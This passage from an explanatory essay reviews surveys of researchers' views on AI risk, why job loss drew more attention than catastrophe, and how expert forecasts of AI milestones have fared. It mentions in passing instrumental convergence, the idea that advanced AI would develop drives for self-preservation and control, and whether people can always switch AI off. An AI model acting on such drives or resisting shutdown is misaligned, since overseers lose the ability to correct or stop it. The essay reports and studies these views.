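Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more concerned, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (−0.23 squared). The contrast was starker for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with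 41% of those who knew it less well. But only about 25 respondents (23%) knew the term, so the 15% is about four people.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but his own experiment gives some reason to doubt this. He randomly assigned people to read an excerpt from one of four texts, including Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and an ordinary news story about AI misuse, and then asked about their beliefs again. Those who read about the danger became at most slightly more concerned, and the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. If sceptics lacked only the argument, reading it should have had some visible effect. However, they read for less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey, so each text had about 22 readers.

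Many people accepted the idea without knowing its name well, so teaching them the term would have added little to what they already believed. About 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well.

Field's sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each camp is. The averages for safety researchers, for instance, come from about ten people at most. But the survey does show that opinions about different dangers are correlated. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool has an obvious reason to put jobs first, because tools have always changed who does the work and people have always been able to switch them off. This fits Ng and LeCun well, though Field did not survey them by name.

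### Reputation, incentives and reporters

Researchers might have avoided admitting worry about extinction in public because the subject sounded like science fiction and they feared for their reputations. If so, they should have expressed more concern in confidence than in public, and to some extent they did. The median researcher gave a disaster on the scale of extinction a 5% chance, which a reader of the press in 2016 would not have guessed. But most of the same researchers also said in confidence that they preferred to work on other problems, so fear for their reputations cannot account for all of their reluctance.

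There is even less evidence that commercial incentives explain why researchers discussed job losses but dismissed catastrophe. In 2023, survey respondents in industry and in academia gave the same median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, although people in industry were less likely to respond. An incentive to protect AI companies would also discourage talk of job losses, which is bad publicity for a company selling automation. Yet Ng spoke freely about jobs while he was Baidu's chief scientist. Incentives may still explain how outspoken particular people are.

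Reporters could also produce a contrast by choosing whom to quote. Conn had four interviewees, and many stories in those years quoted the same few well-known people. Even a single interviewee could have been enough. In 2023, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A reporter could truthfully describe such a person either as hopeful or as seeing a real risk of extinction.

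An individual researcher would not have been a reliable guide to what the field thought. According to AI Impacts, more than half of the 2016 respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, although their forecasts varied enormously. Their views on its effects varied too. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) ordered every respondent's probabilities by pessimism. The most obvious change between 2016 and 2022 was a new group of very pessimistic respondents, although the median stayed at 5%.

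Selective quotation probably exaggerated the division between the two concerns, but it did not create it, because the same pattern appears in confidential answers. Most researchers accepted in principle the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they expected automation much sooner. Catastrophe seemed distant, and they saw no obvious way to help prevent it. These reasons explain more of the difference than ignorance or self-interest does, though not all of it.

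### How the timing forecasts have fared

If distance carried much of the weight, the quality of the forecasts matters. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and enough time has passed to check many of the answers. The dates below are the years by which their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds, a video game | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
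| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |
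| Prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Some open problems solved with AI by 2026 |

Two people scored the forecasts in 2023, before the results in mathematics. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts' forecasts implied about nine. He also calculated the experts' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The experts scored 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests they had some idea of which tasks were harder.

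In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander listed almost the same successes and at first found the forecasts' accuracy "mind-boggling". He counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. His own table shows at least seven that were too early, although two of those were off by only a year. He most admired the forecast that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023, but that date came from only half the sample. The other half gave it a 25% chance by 2026.

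Alexander became less impressed after he checked the 2022 survey. Its respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though AI had reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and judges ruled that it met five of the milestones, which respondents had put between four and ten years away. Alexander suspects that people often give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever year it is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half of the six years it would have moved if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. The good results of 2016 may therefore have been partly luck.

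The forecasts that proved too early were mostly about games and robotics. The worst was for Angry Birds, which researchers were 90% sure AI would master within six years but which it still hadn't mastered in 2023. The forecasts for laundry and StarCraft were also too early. Levermore found that progress was generally slower than the experts expected in games and robotics, and faster in text and code.

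The researchers' largest error in the other direction was about mathematics. In 2016 they put AI success in the Putnam competition about 34 years away and research-level theorem proving about 43. By 2022, according to Alexander, they had shortened those forecasts, to 2027 and 2037. DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal in 2024 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90.

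In January 2026, AI helped to solve some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 33 years before the forecast date for research-level proofs. But the 2016 milestone requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, routinely and without help, and they have to be good enough for top journals, so a strict judge might still say it hasn't been met.

Researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates had given both mathematical tasks a 5% chance of being achieved within ten years. One or two misses cannot prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since unlikely things sometimes happen, but they do worsen the score. In 2023 Levermore could count low probabilities for these tasks as good forecasts, but a 5% forecast of something that happens scores 0.90. If the other forecasts had kept their scores, the Putnam result would have raised the average from 0.21 to about 0.24.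 Counting the theorems as achieved too would raise it to about 0.27, which is worse than forecasting 50% for everything.

One likely reason for the error is that a computer can check a formal proof. A system can attempt a proof many times and learn from the attempts that pass, much as AlphaGo learned from games it won, but a robot folding laundry gets no such quick and reliable feedback. If that is right, the early success in mathematics is weaker evidence than it seems that HLMI is near, because HLMI would also have to do physical tasks such as folding laundry. But that success also weakens the case for dismissing the danger because HLMI is far off. Russell's argument concerns machines that make high-quality decisions, and an AI can be extremely good at reasoning and programming while robots are still clumsy.

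Experts still give distant dates for the broadest milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century, and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel also forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes, which was already within the range of the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year.
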